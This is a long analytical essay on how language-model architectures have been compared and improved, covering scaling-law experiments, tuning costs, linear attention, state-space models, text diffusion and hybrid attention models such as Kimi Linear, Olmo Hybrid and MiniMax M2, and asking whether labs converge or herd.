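Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. A newer way of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44.

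These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network widely used before the transformer. The same multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

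One study trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million to see how the transformer's advantage changed with size. The fitted scaling exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. It was 0.089 for a transformer without four later improvements, so those improvements hardly affected how well the transformer scaled.

The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at the better loss of 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that researchers were using in 2017 implies a gain of about 77.

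Gundlach and colleagues also reconstructed progress up to 2023, for which they estimate a typical training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. They estimate a 3,360-fold total gain, the product of a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from improvements that help equally at every size. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88% of the total.

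The 88% is a rough estimate, because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and an extrapolation across about five powers of ten in compute. If the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The LSTM might also scale better with more thorough tuning. The rise from 7.9 to 29 is more reliable, because it falls within the range of the experiments.

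Even the smallest of these comparisons favoured the transformer. A lab that ran one would have picked the right design but badly underestimated its value.

### When the better design starts out worse

Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than their rivals in small models but better in large ones. As an invented example, let x be compute divided by 10^18, and suppose the old method's reducible loss is x^−0.05 and the new method's is 1.10x^−0.06. The new method's loss is 10% higher at x = 1 but falls slightly faster as compute grows.

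| Compute | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 times as much |
| 10^20 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.37 times as much |
| 10^22 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.94 times as much |
| 10^24 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10^26 | 0.398 | 0.364 | 5.9 times as much |

At 10^20 operations, the new method is 5% worse than the old one and seems to waste nearly two-thirds of its compute. The two perform equally well near 1.4 × 10^22, and by 10^26 the old method would need about six times as much compute to match the new one.

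A lab that sees the new method's deficit halve between 10^18 and 10^20 could predict that it will eventually overtake the old one, but that prediction depends on a tiny difference between the exponents. If they differed by 0.005 instead of 0.01, the new method would be 7.5% behind at 10^20 instead of 5%, and the crossing point would move from 1.4 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^26. A small measurement error could therefore make a valuable discovery look like a method that helps only at a scale hardly anybody can reach, or the reverse.

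*Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a 2023 comparison of ten language-model architectures, trained and evaluated in the same way, in which the ranking changed with scale. Small tests can also make a method look better than it would at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality training data helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

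Crossing curves could make labs' mistakes correlated even if the labs never copied one another. When a good design fails one lab's test through bad luck, another lab's independent test may still show its value. But if the design is worse at the size everyone tests but better at larger sizes, every lab will reject it. Each lab will have followed its own evidence, so this is convergence rather than herding.

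### The ArchSpace procedure

Wang and colleagues' ArchSpace platform has one of the most detailed published procedures for comparing architectures at small scale. Researchers train the new design and an established one on the same data at compute budgets of 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 operations. They fit a scaling law to each design and compare the curves.

The researchers can choose how thoroughly to tune the new design. Two of the most important settings are the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between corrections. The run counts and totals below follow from the procedure's budgets, using its example of a four-by-four grid for the most thorough option. Reusing parts of runs would lower the totals.

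| Setting | What researchers tune | Training runs | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because they copy the established design's settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| 2 | Model size and amount of data | 20 to 30 | 6 to 9 × 10^20 |
| 3 | Learning rate and batch size as well | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^22 |

Copying the settings from an existing design is reasonable when testing a small change to it. A radically different design is more likely to need its own settings, and finding them can take 64 to 96 times as much compute. More unusual ideas therefore take more compute to test fairly, which gives researchers another reason to prefer modest changes to the transformer.

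In the second stage, researchers train models with a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. They then train the models on another 10 billion tokens in much longer passages, and test them on mathematics, question answering and the use of long texts. They do this to check whether an advantage lasts through longer training and improves the models' abilities as well as their loss.

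Wang and colleagues' own trial shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. Their scaling laws predicted the loss of models trained with up to ten times the largest budget to within 0.5%. But in the billion-parameter runs, the best learning rate was about 3.6 times the predicted one. Runs with lower learning rates were ahead for most of the training, and the best run overtook them only in the final phase, when the learning rate falls. A lab that stopped early to save money would have chosen a learning rate that was too low.

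The new method in the invented example would fail every stage of this procedure. It would be behind at all five budgets, and still about 2% behind at the 1.5 × 10^21 operations that ArchSpace's billion-parameter run requires. The crossing point is about 140 times the largest budget, far beyond the range in which Wang and colleagues checked their predictions.

### How untuned settings can bury a good idea

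Training settings can affect a model's loss about as much as its architecture does. In Wang and colleagues' runs, changing the learning rate and batch size of one model with a billion parameters altered its final loss by up to 1%. The best versions of their two established designs differed by 1.3% at 10^20 operations. Poor settings could therefore make a new design that is 1% better than its rival appear only equal to it.

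The problem is worse in very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

They also found that 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss in their smallest models, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters. Someone who tries four combinations at random therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Researchers have already spent years finding good settings for transformers. If they try only four combinations on a new architecture, they may be comparing a well-tuned transformer with a badly tuned alternative.

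Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments can work if researchers tune them properly. To show this, they revisited where to put a transformer's normalisation steps. The original transformer had them after each main operation, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before it. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with 1,535 small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

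However, they couldn't reach it by extrapolation alone. When they let each design's scaling law have its own floor, the original placement appeared to do better at sizes beyond those they tested. They preferred the newer placement because it was easier to tune and scaled better at the sizes they had tested. A cautious lab would use the same reasoning to reject the new method in the invented example.

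The approach also requires training both designs on the same data, because a model's loss reliably indicates its abilities only when the data stays the same. The approach would be much harder to use for a system that learns mainly from video or from its own actions.

### How small runs misled the field about model size

The field has already made one expensive mistake by relying on small models. In a 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models about 5.4 times larger and train them on only 1.9 times as much data.

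*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) corrected this advice. DeepMind trained over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

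Chinchilla also beat large models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the corrected rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two. Competing labs had made the same mistake of training on too little data for their models' size, although Gundlach and colleagues note that it is often unclear which formula a developer followed.

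Much of the error came from choices that mainly affected small models. Kaplan and colleagues used a long warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts its length at about 1.57 billion tokens. Under the corrected rule, a model with 50 million parameters needs only about 1 billion training tokens, so it would finish training before the warm-up ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues also left some parameters out of their count, and these make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one.

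Small tests would have given little warning of how much compute the original advice wasted. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the corrected advice makes almost no difference at 10^19 operations, but is equivalent to having 3.4 times the compute at 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. DeepMind corrected the advice after only two years by testing larger models, and the correction needed no new architecture. A mistaken rejection of an architecture could last longer, because nobody trains large versions of a design that the field has dropped.

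### Whether tiny tests can screen architectures

In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) argue that researchers can rule out many architectures long before this stage. They built 14 artificial tasks, such as repeating a sequence after a delay, sorting symbols and checking whether brackets match, and tested seven architectures on them with parameter budgets of 1,000 to 100,000. In their view, a design that can't do such tasks, or come close to a transformer on them, isn't worth training on huge amounts of text.

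On the harder version of the copying task, the best transformers made no errors and the best LSTM got 84% wrong. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues conclude that transformers, Mamba (which keeps a compressed summary of earlier text) and xLSTM (an updated LSTM) are the only serious candidates for large-scale training.

This fits the history of the LSTM, but the researchers already knew how well most of these architectures had done in larger models, so the test hasn't yet predicted anything new. The results also depend on the version of the task. Mamba got 51% wrong on the easier sorting task but made no errors on the harder one, which came with more training examples. An echo state network, whose internal connections stay random throughout training, copied the short sequences perfectly but got 70% wrong on the longer ones. A lab that used only the easier versions could have dropped Mamba and kept the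 echo state network.

Tiny tests are probably most useful for finding a fundamental weakness, such as a memory too small to hold a long sequence. They can't show how quickly a design's language prediction improves as training grows from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues recommend using CogScale alongside tests on large collections of text. A pass is a reason to continue, but a failure should end a project only if the researchers can explain why more parameters or data wouldn't fix it.

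### What a fair test costs and who can pay

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight GPUs in three days. ArchSpace's search for good settings for a billion-parameter model took far more compute, about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, or 11 times as much as a single run with the chosen settings. For a rough idea of prices, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

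| Experiment | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ArchSpace's five budgets with copied settings | 1.4 × 10^20 | $250 |
| The same budgets with the most thorough tuning | up to 1.4 × 10^22 | $24,000 |
| ArchSpace's search with a billion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10^22 | $28,000 |
| One run at 10^24 | 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| One run at 10^26 | 10^26 | $174 million |

These prices leave out salaries and the cost of writing fast software for an unfamiliar design. Even so, many university groups could pay for the small tests. In the invented example, a group relying on those tests would reject the better method, because a convincing gain of 2.4 would appear only at 10^24. Ten runs at that size to try different settings would cost $17 million.

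A well-funded start-up could afford that, but would be staking much of its money on one idea. A frontier developer that trains its main model with 10^26 operations could do all ten runs with a tenth of that compute. The organisations best able to test a rival to the transformer are therefore those that have invested most in transformers. They also have other uses for the chips, since Lourie and colleagues report that experiments already cost developers more than the final training run.

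Growing compute budgets may eventually make good designs easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. By the same reasoning, a lab that tried the invented method at 10^26 operations could choose poor settings and still see that it was better. But a lab that rejected the method at 10^20 operations would have little reason to try it again with a million times as much compute.

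## Attempts to replace the transformer in language models

Labs rarely train a large version of a design that underperforms in small tests, but substitutes for attention have been an exception. Attention, the operation that connects each word with every earlier one, requires a lot of computation on long texts. A substitute that worked equally well with less computation would save a lab money, so several companies have paid for large trials.

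### Why attention is expensive

For each word, a transformer layer computes three lists of numbers called a key, a value and a query. The key works like a label, the value holds the content filed under that label, and the query is a search term. The layer compares the current word's query q with the key k of each word so far by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. This sum is written q·k. The layer then gives each word a weight proportional to e^(q·k) and outputs the weighted average of the words' values.

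A text of 1,000 words takes about 500,000 of these comparisons, and one of 10,000 words takes about 50 million. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while the work in the rest of the model grows in proportion to the length.

Memory is often the tighter limit. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Suppose a model has 48 layers with 8 key-value heads each, so that each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. If each key or value is 128 numbers long and each number takes 2 bytes, one token takes 48 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 25.8 GB. That is about a third of the memory on an Nvidia H100 chip, and every conversation needs its own store.

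If only one layer in four used full attention, the store would shrink to 6.4 GB. The other 36 layers would each need a fixed-size memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which this memory takes about 1.1 MB per layer, so 36 layers would add about 40 MB. A group of chips with 400 GB to spare could then handle 61 novel-length conversations at once instead of 15. The savings also apply to training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of long attempts.

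### Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet

Linear attention, the simplest substitute, drops the exponential and weights each value by q·k itself. This small change lets the layer add up the past once instead of searching it again for every word. The sum of (q·k)v over all words so far equals S q, where S is the sum of v kᵀ, a grid made by multiplying every number in v by every number in k. The layer therefore needs to keep only S, which it updates after each word:

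S′ = S + v kᵀ

S stays the same size however long the text is, but the values stored in it interfere with one another. If a layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). Looking up the first key then returns 11 instead of 5, and looking up the second returns 13 instead of 10.

The delta rule reduces this problem by checking what the memory already returns for a key before writing to it:

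S′ = S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the error, and β, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of it the layer corrects. In the example, looking up the second key before the update returns 3, so the error is 7. With β at 1, S becomes (9.2, 5.6) and the second key correctly returns 10. The first key now returns 9.2, though, so storing the new fact has distorted the old one.

Gated DeltaNet adds a fading factor α, between 0 and 1, to clear out old material:

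S′ = αS(I − βk kᵀ) + βv kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when multiplied by it. If α is 1, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. If α stays at 0.99, fading alone reduces an item to 37% of its strength after 100 words. The model computes new values of α and β from each word, so it can learn to keep a name for a long time and clear its memory when the subject changes. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot introduced in 2025, gives each position in the key its own α, so one part of the memory can fade quickly while another hardly fades.

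### Mamba and state-space models

Mamba came from control engineering, where a state-space model describes how a system's internal state h changes over time in response to an input x. Adapted to text, the update in the first two versions is:

h′ = e^(ΔA)h + ΔBx

The output is C·h, where h is the state. Because A is negative, the old state fades with each word, and it fades more when the step size Δ is larger. The model computes Δ for each word. If A is −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new word twenty times as much weight.

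If we call B the key, x the value and C the query, this is linear attention with fading. Two groups of researchers started from different theories and arrived at nearly the same operation, which copying doesn't easily explain. The second version, Mamba-2, simplified A to a single number so that GPUs could train it faster, but lost some quality.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, made three changes. The first brings the previous word's input into each update:

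h′ = e^(ΔA)h + (1 − λ)Δe^(ΔA)B₋x₋ + λΔBx

B₋x₋ is the previous word's term, and λ sets the balance between it and the current word's term. When λ is 1, the formula is the same as Mamba-2's.

The second change lets the state rotate as well as fade. A layer can then compute whether a text contains an odd or even number of 1s by rotating its state half a turn at every 1, so that the state's final direction gives the answer. A state that can only fade cannot do this, and Mamba-2 did no better than chance on such tasks.

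The third change makes fuller use of the hardware. When Mamba generates a word, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. Mamba does about 2.5 operations per byte moved, while an H100 chip can do about 295. Mamba-3 can do up to four times as many operations each time it loads the state, which improves the model without slowing generation much. However, the training code for the version that does this runs at about half the speed.

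Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On average, the best Mamba-3 model scored 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. So a model with no attention can beat a transformer of the same size, at least on these tests. However, the tests mostly use short passages, where a fixed-size memory loses little information.

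### What a fixed-size memory loses

Two keys don't interfere if they are at right angles. The keys in Olmo Hybrid's fixed-size memories are 96 numbers long, so at most 96 of them can all be at right angles to one another. Each of the 30 memories in a layer can therefore hold 96 items perfectly, and any further items must overlap with earlier ones. Better update rules improve the selection of what is kept, but they can't remove the limit. There is also no way for the layer to predict which detail a user will ask about, such as one telephone number among thousands. Full attention avoids the problem by keeping everything.

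Merrill and colleagues tested this with short computer programs. When a model had to look up one entry in a list of 0s and 1s, a transformer was nearly perfect, while a pure Gated DeltaNet model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128. Guessing would give 50%. Other programs changed a set of variables step by step, and the model had to give the value of one of them at the end. On these, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as programs grew longer, while Gated DeltaNet stayed nearly perfect.

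A hybrid that combined both operations did well on both tasks. It was also the only model to solve longer versions of a third task, in which the model had to work out the final position of a pointer and then look up the entry there. This depended on Merrill and colleagues' doubling of the correction β in the update rule, which lets an update reverse part of the memory, much as Mamba-3's rotation does. Without the doubling, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57%. Alibaba and Moonshot left the doubling out of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, so there may be easy improvements that developers of large models haven't yet adopted.

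### Text diffusion

Text diffusion addresses a different inefficiency. An ordinary language model has to finish each token before it can start the next. A diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks, fills in several at once, and repeats until none are left. To train it, developers hide a random share of the words in a text and have the model predict them from the rest.

Filling in several blanks at once can produce words that don't fit together. If a sentence needs a two-word American city, "New York" and "Los Angeles" may both be likely, and a model that picks each word separately can write "Los York". Filling in fewer blanks per round avoids this but is slower.

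In 2025 Chinese researchers trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion generated nearly 1,500 tokens a second. It roughly matched the company's small Flash-Lite model at programming, but scored 40% on a difficult science test where Flash-Lite scored 57%. These results make diffusion a serious option for fast, cheap models, but they don't show that it could produce the most capable ones. Most text diffusion models use a transformer to predict the missing text, so they are alternatives to left-to-right generation more than to the transformer.

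### The largest fair comparisons

A fair comparison requires training two designs of the same size on the same data, which few organisations can afford at a large scale. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) reports one of the best such comparisons. Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. One model used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in one layer out of four, and filled the remaining layers with Gated DeltaNet in one model and Kimi Delta Attention in the other.

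| Test (score out of 100) | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding and using facts in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

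The Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed about as well as full attention, but slightly worse on long texts. Kimi Linear was better on most tests, so the choice of substitute mattered as much as the decision to use one. Zhang and colleagues claim a sizeable margin over full attention on every task, but the detailed results in *Kimi Linear* show several exceptions. For example, after further training on instructions, full attention scored 62.6 on EvalPlus, compared with 61.0 for Kimi Linear.

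Kimi Linear needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values than the full-attention model, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. It processed a million tokens of input 2.9 times as fast, but the two models took about the same time to process 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Moonshot also tried different mixtures in smaller models, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity on a separate set of texts was 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.66 with half the layers replaced and 5.65 with three-quarters replaced. It rose to 5.70 with seven of every eight layers replaced and 5.82 with fifteen of every sixteen. The mixture hardly affects quality within a fairly wide range, and replacing more layers reduces computation.

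Merrill and colleagues ran a longer comparison in 2026 between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
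| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. The two models trained at about the same speed, so the hybrid saved similar shares of compute. But three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only about the previous 4,000 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet beats sliding windows, but it didn't test either against full attention in every layer. Merrill and colleagues also changed the batch size and the data for a later training stage, which could account for some of the difference in final scores.

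They also fitted scaling laws to smaller models, using the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With α and β both fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, so the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce the last term to the same value. This ratio ranges from 1.1 to 3 across the ends of the two 95% confidence intervals. When they let the exponents vary, they couldn't reliably tell whether loss falls faster with scale for one design than for the other. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, by contrast, came mostly from a better exponent and kept growing with scale.

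Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that text contains many small tasks, and that a design able to perform more kinds of task learns a larger share of them from the same data. This would explain why a model that is better at following variables in a program might also score better on a general knowledge test.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Qwen3.5-style hybrid and an Olmo 3-style transformer, each with a billion parameters. The hybrid scored 57.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 36.1. But the researchers tuned the training settings only for the hybrid and gave the transformer 16% less compute, which could explain most of the gap. Such unequal treatment usually disadvantages the alternatives to the transformer.

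By May 2026 some researchers assumed a hybrid design from the start. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares Mamba-2, Kimi Delta Attention and a new version of Gated DeltaNet in models with 31.6 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. All three models are hybrids with identical full-attention layers, and the experiment includes no ordinary transformer.

Even Olmo Hybrid's training took only about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 operations is 400 times larger, and nobody has published a comparison of architectures near that size.

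### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built large hybrids before most of its rivals. Its Text-01 and M1 models used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule, in seven of every eight layers. Its next model, M2, returned to full attention in every layer. According to *Deep Dive into MiniMax-M2* (2026), M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, so MiniMax accepted the extra computation of full attention at a very large scale.

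Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax posted on Sun's behalf. The company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests at the time, but larger hybrids were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team built a cheaper test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether that test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test had found.

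Linear attention also had practical problems. It is more sensitive to rounding errors, which had caused serious trouble in M1's reinforcement learning. It also complicates prefix caching, which saves companies money by storing the computation for the start of a conversation and reusing it when the user sends another message. Full attention stores each word separately, so a company can reuse the stored work up to any point in the conversation. Because linear attention blends the words into a fixed-size memory, the company has to save copies of that memory at the right moments. Sun thought these problems were solvable, but that efficient attention still had "some way to go".

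MiniMax also tried switching a model from full attention to sliding windows after training it, and performance fell as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the parts of a model that retrieve facts from distant parts of the text form early in pre-training, and later training barely changes them. If that is right, a lab can't save compute by testing a new form of attention on an existing model and has to train a new one from scratch.

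MiniMax (2025) posted this explanation on Hugging Face on 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot submitted the Kimi Linear paper. The two Chinese labs had access to the same public research but reached opposite conclusions, which is hard to explain by simple herding.

The two sets of results may be compatible. MiniMax's Lightning Attention lacks the delta rule, as does Mamba-2, which failed every task in Moonshot's small recall tests. MiniMax also kept fewer full-attention layers than Moonshot found best. Its failure may therefore have come from using a weak substitute for full attention in too many layers. But Moonshot's comparison used far less compute than M2, and MiniMax had found its problem only at a larger scale, so Kimi Linear alone couldn't settle the question.

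Labs seldom announce a dead end, and MiniMax's announcement could easily have discouraged others. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a developer whose team was working on hybrids, describes the first reaction as fear of wasting compute on something a large lab had already ruled out. Within days, many people online had decided that efficient attention was dead, though MiniMax had not said so. If Moonshot and Alibaba had drawn the same conclusion, the field might have dropped hybrids because of one company's experience with one version.

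MiniMax changed its approach again within months. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes M3's switch to sparse attention, which keeps every key and value but has each word use only a selection of them. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) gives the company's figures for a million-token text as 9.7 times faster reading and 15.6 times faster writing. Sparse attention reduces the work without compressing earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so it avoids the weakness that had worried MiniMax most.

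### Hybrids in the largest open models

Several of the largest open models are now hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses nearly the same mixture. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention.

In November 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which replaced those 24 layers with sparse attention. A learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each word, so no layer now attends to the whole text. Those layers still store the earlier words, and the selector can pick different ones at the next step.

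The engineering problems that Sun listed also turned out to be manageable. Kimi (2026) reports that Moonshot wrote new prefix-caching code for K3 and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. On programming work, more than 90% of the input to Moonshot's service now comes from the cache. Because the code is public, other labs can adopt the design with less engineering work than Moonshot needed.

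Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* finds that Zhipu's model uses 34 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 layers of a sparse attention developed by DeepSeek.

Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and the Allen Institute, which built Olmo Hybrid, have all settled on about three low-compute layers to each high-compute one. Alibaba used that ratio in Qwen3-Next a month before the Kimi Linear paper, so Moonshot may have had it in mind. But Moonshot tested four mixtures and found that this one did best, which makes its choice look more like convergence than herding. Still, the results varied little when low-compute layers made up between half and seven-eighths of the total, so they don't explain why all four developers would choose exactly three to one.

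Software still limits which substitutes get this far. Barber (2026) points out in *LLMs are complicated now* that a lab can tolerate a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower during tests, but not one that runs ten times slower. Tools such as FlexAttention help by generating reasonably fast code for a family of attention methods, but not for methods outside it.

### Whether any substitute could have leapt ahead

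The first Mamba probably came closest to replacing the transformer. Its December 2023 paper reported that a 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size. If that advantage had lasted or grown in larger models, a lab that switched early could have gained a substantial lead. But researchers found that models of this kind were poor at copying and recall, and they usually fixed this by putting some attention layers back.

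The gains from hybrids are useful but too small to count as a sudden advance. Olmo Hybrid's savings of 35% and 49% correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier, but that figure also reflects better data, better training methods and several other design changes. Hybrid attention was thus one part of an ordinary year's progress at one lab. K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall when it came out, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) puts it third on Artificial Analysis's index.

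Hybrids could make a bigger difference with very long texts. An AI agent that works for days builds up a long record, and a lab that can afford six times as much of this work might train better agents. But rivals can get similar savings from sparse attention, so switching to linear attention first doesn't give a lab an exclusive advantage.

One can reasonably argue that hybrids are a new paradigm. Merrill and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a hybrid can solve some problems that neither a transformer nor a Gated DeltaNet model can solve alone, even if those models are given extra blank tokens. One such problem is deciding whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true. The difference is smaller in practice because a transformer can overcome much of its limitation by writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

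Hybrids still belong to the existing paradigm in the sense that matters for monoculture, because they keep its training methods, data and chips. A Gated DeltaNet layer even takes the same queries, keys and values as the attention layer it replaces. If a shortage of good text or a weakness in reinforcement learning held back transformers, it would hold back hybrids too. Larger departures, such as systems that learn mainly from video or from their own actions, would be more likely to fail for different reasons.

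The history of hybrid models counts against the strongest claims of herding. Labs tested alternatives to attention at considerable expense, disagreed about the results and adopted the parts that worked, though they might be slower to adopt an idea that needed new chips or data.

### What outsiders don't know about closed models

The largest documented hybrids are all open models, mostly Chinese. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 uses full attention, a hybrid or something else. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS alternates between full attention and sliding-window attention, but it dates from August 2025, and the company may never have used the same design in its best models.

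K3's lag behind the closed models is therefore no evidence against hybrids, since those models may be hybrids too. Prices are also weak evidence of a model's architecture. A company that charges little for long texts might have found a form of attention that needs less computation, but it might also have better chips or be willing to lose money. If one of the three had replaced attention entirely, its rivals might find out long before the public did, by hiring someone who had worked on it.

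## World models, brain-inspired systems and learning from experience

A language model with more efficient attention still learns mainly by predicting text, and it stops learning when its developer finishes training it. Several prominent researchers think these are the main limits, and that changing the transformer's layers won't remove them. Some want AI to learn from video how the physical world behaves. Others want it to learn from the results of its own actions, or to work more like a brain.

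### World models and joint-embedding prediction

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, often in response to actions. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

LeCun wants AI systems to do the same, and also to understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions. He repeated in July 2026 that language models are a dead end (Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). 蒋 cites a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, so it probably hadn't learned a usable map of the city. But it was trained only on directions, so it is a poor guide to large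 models that also train on images and programming tasks.

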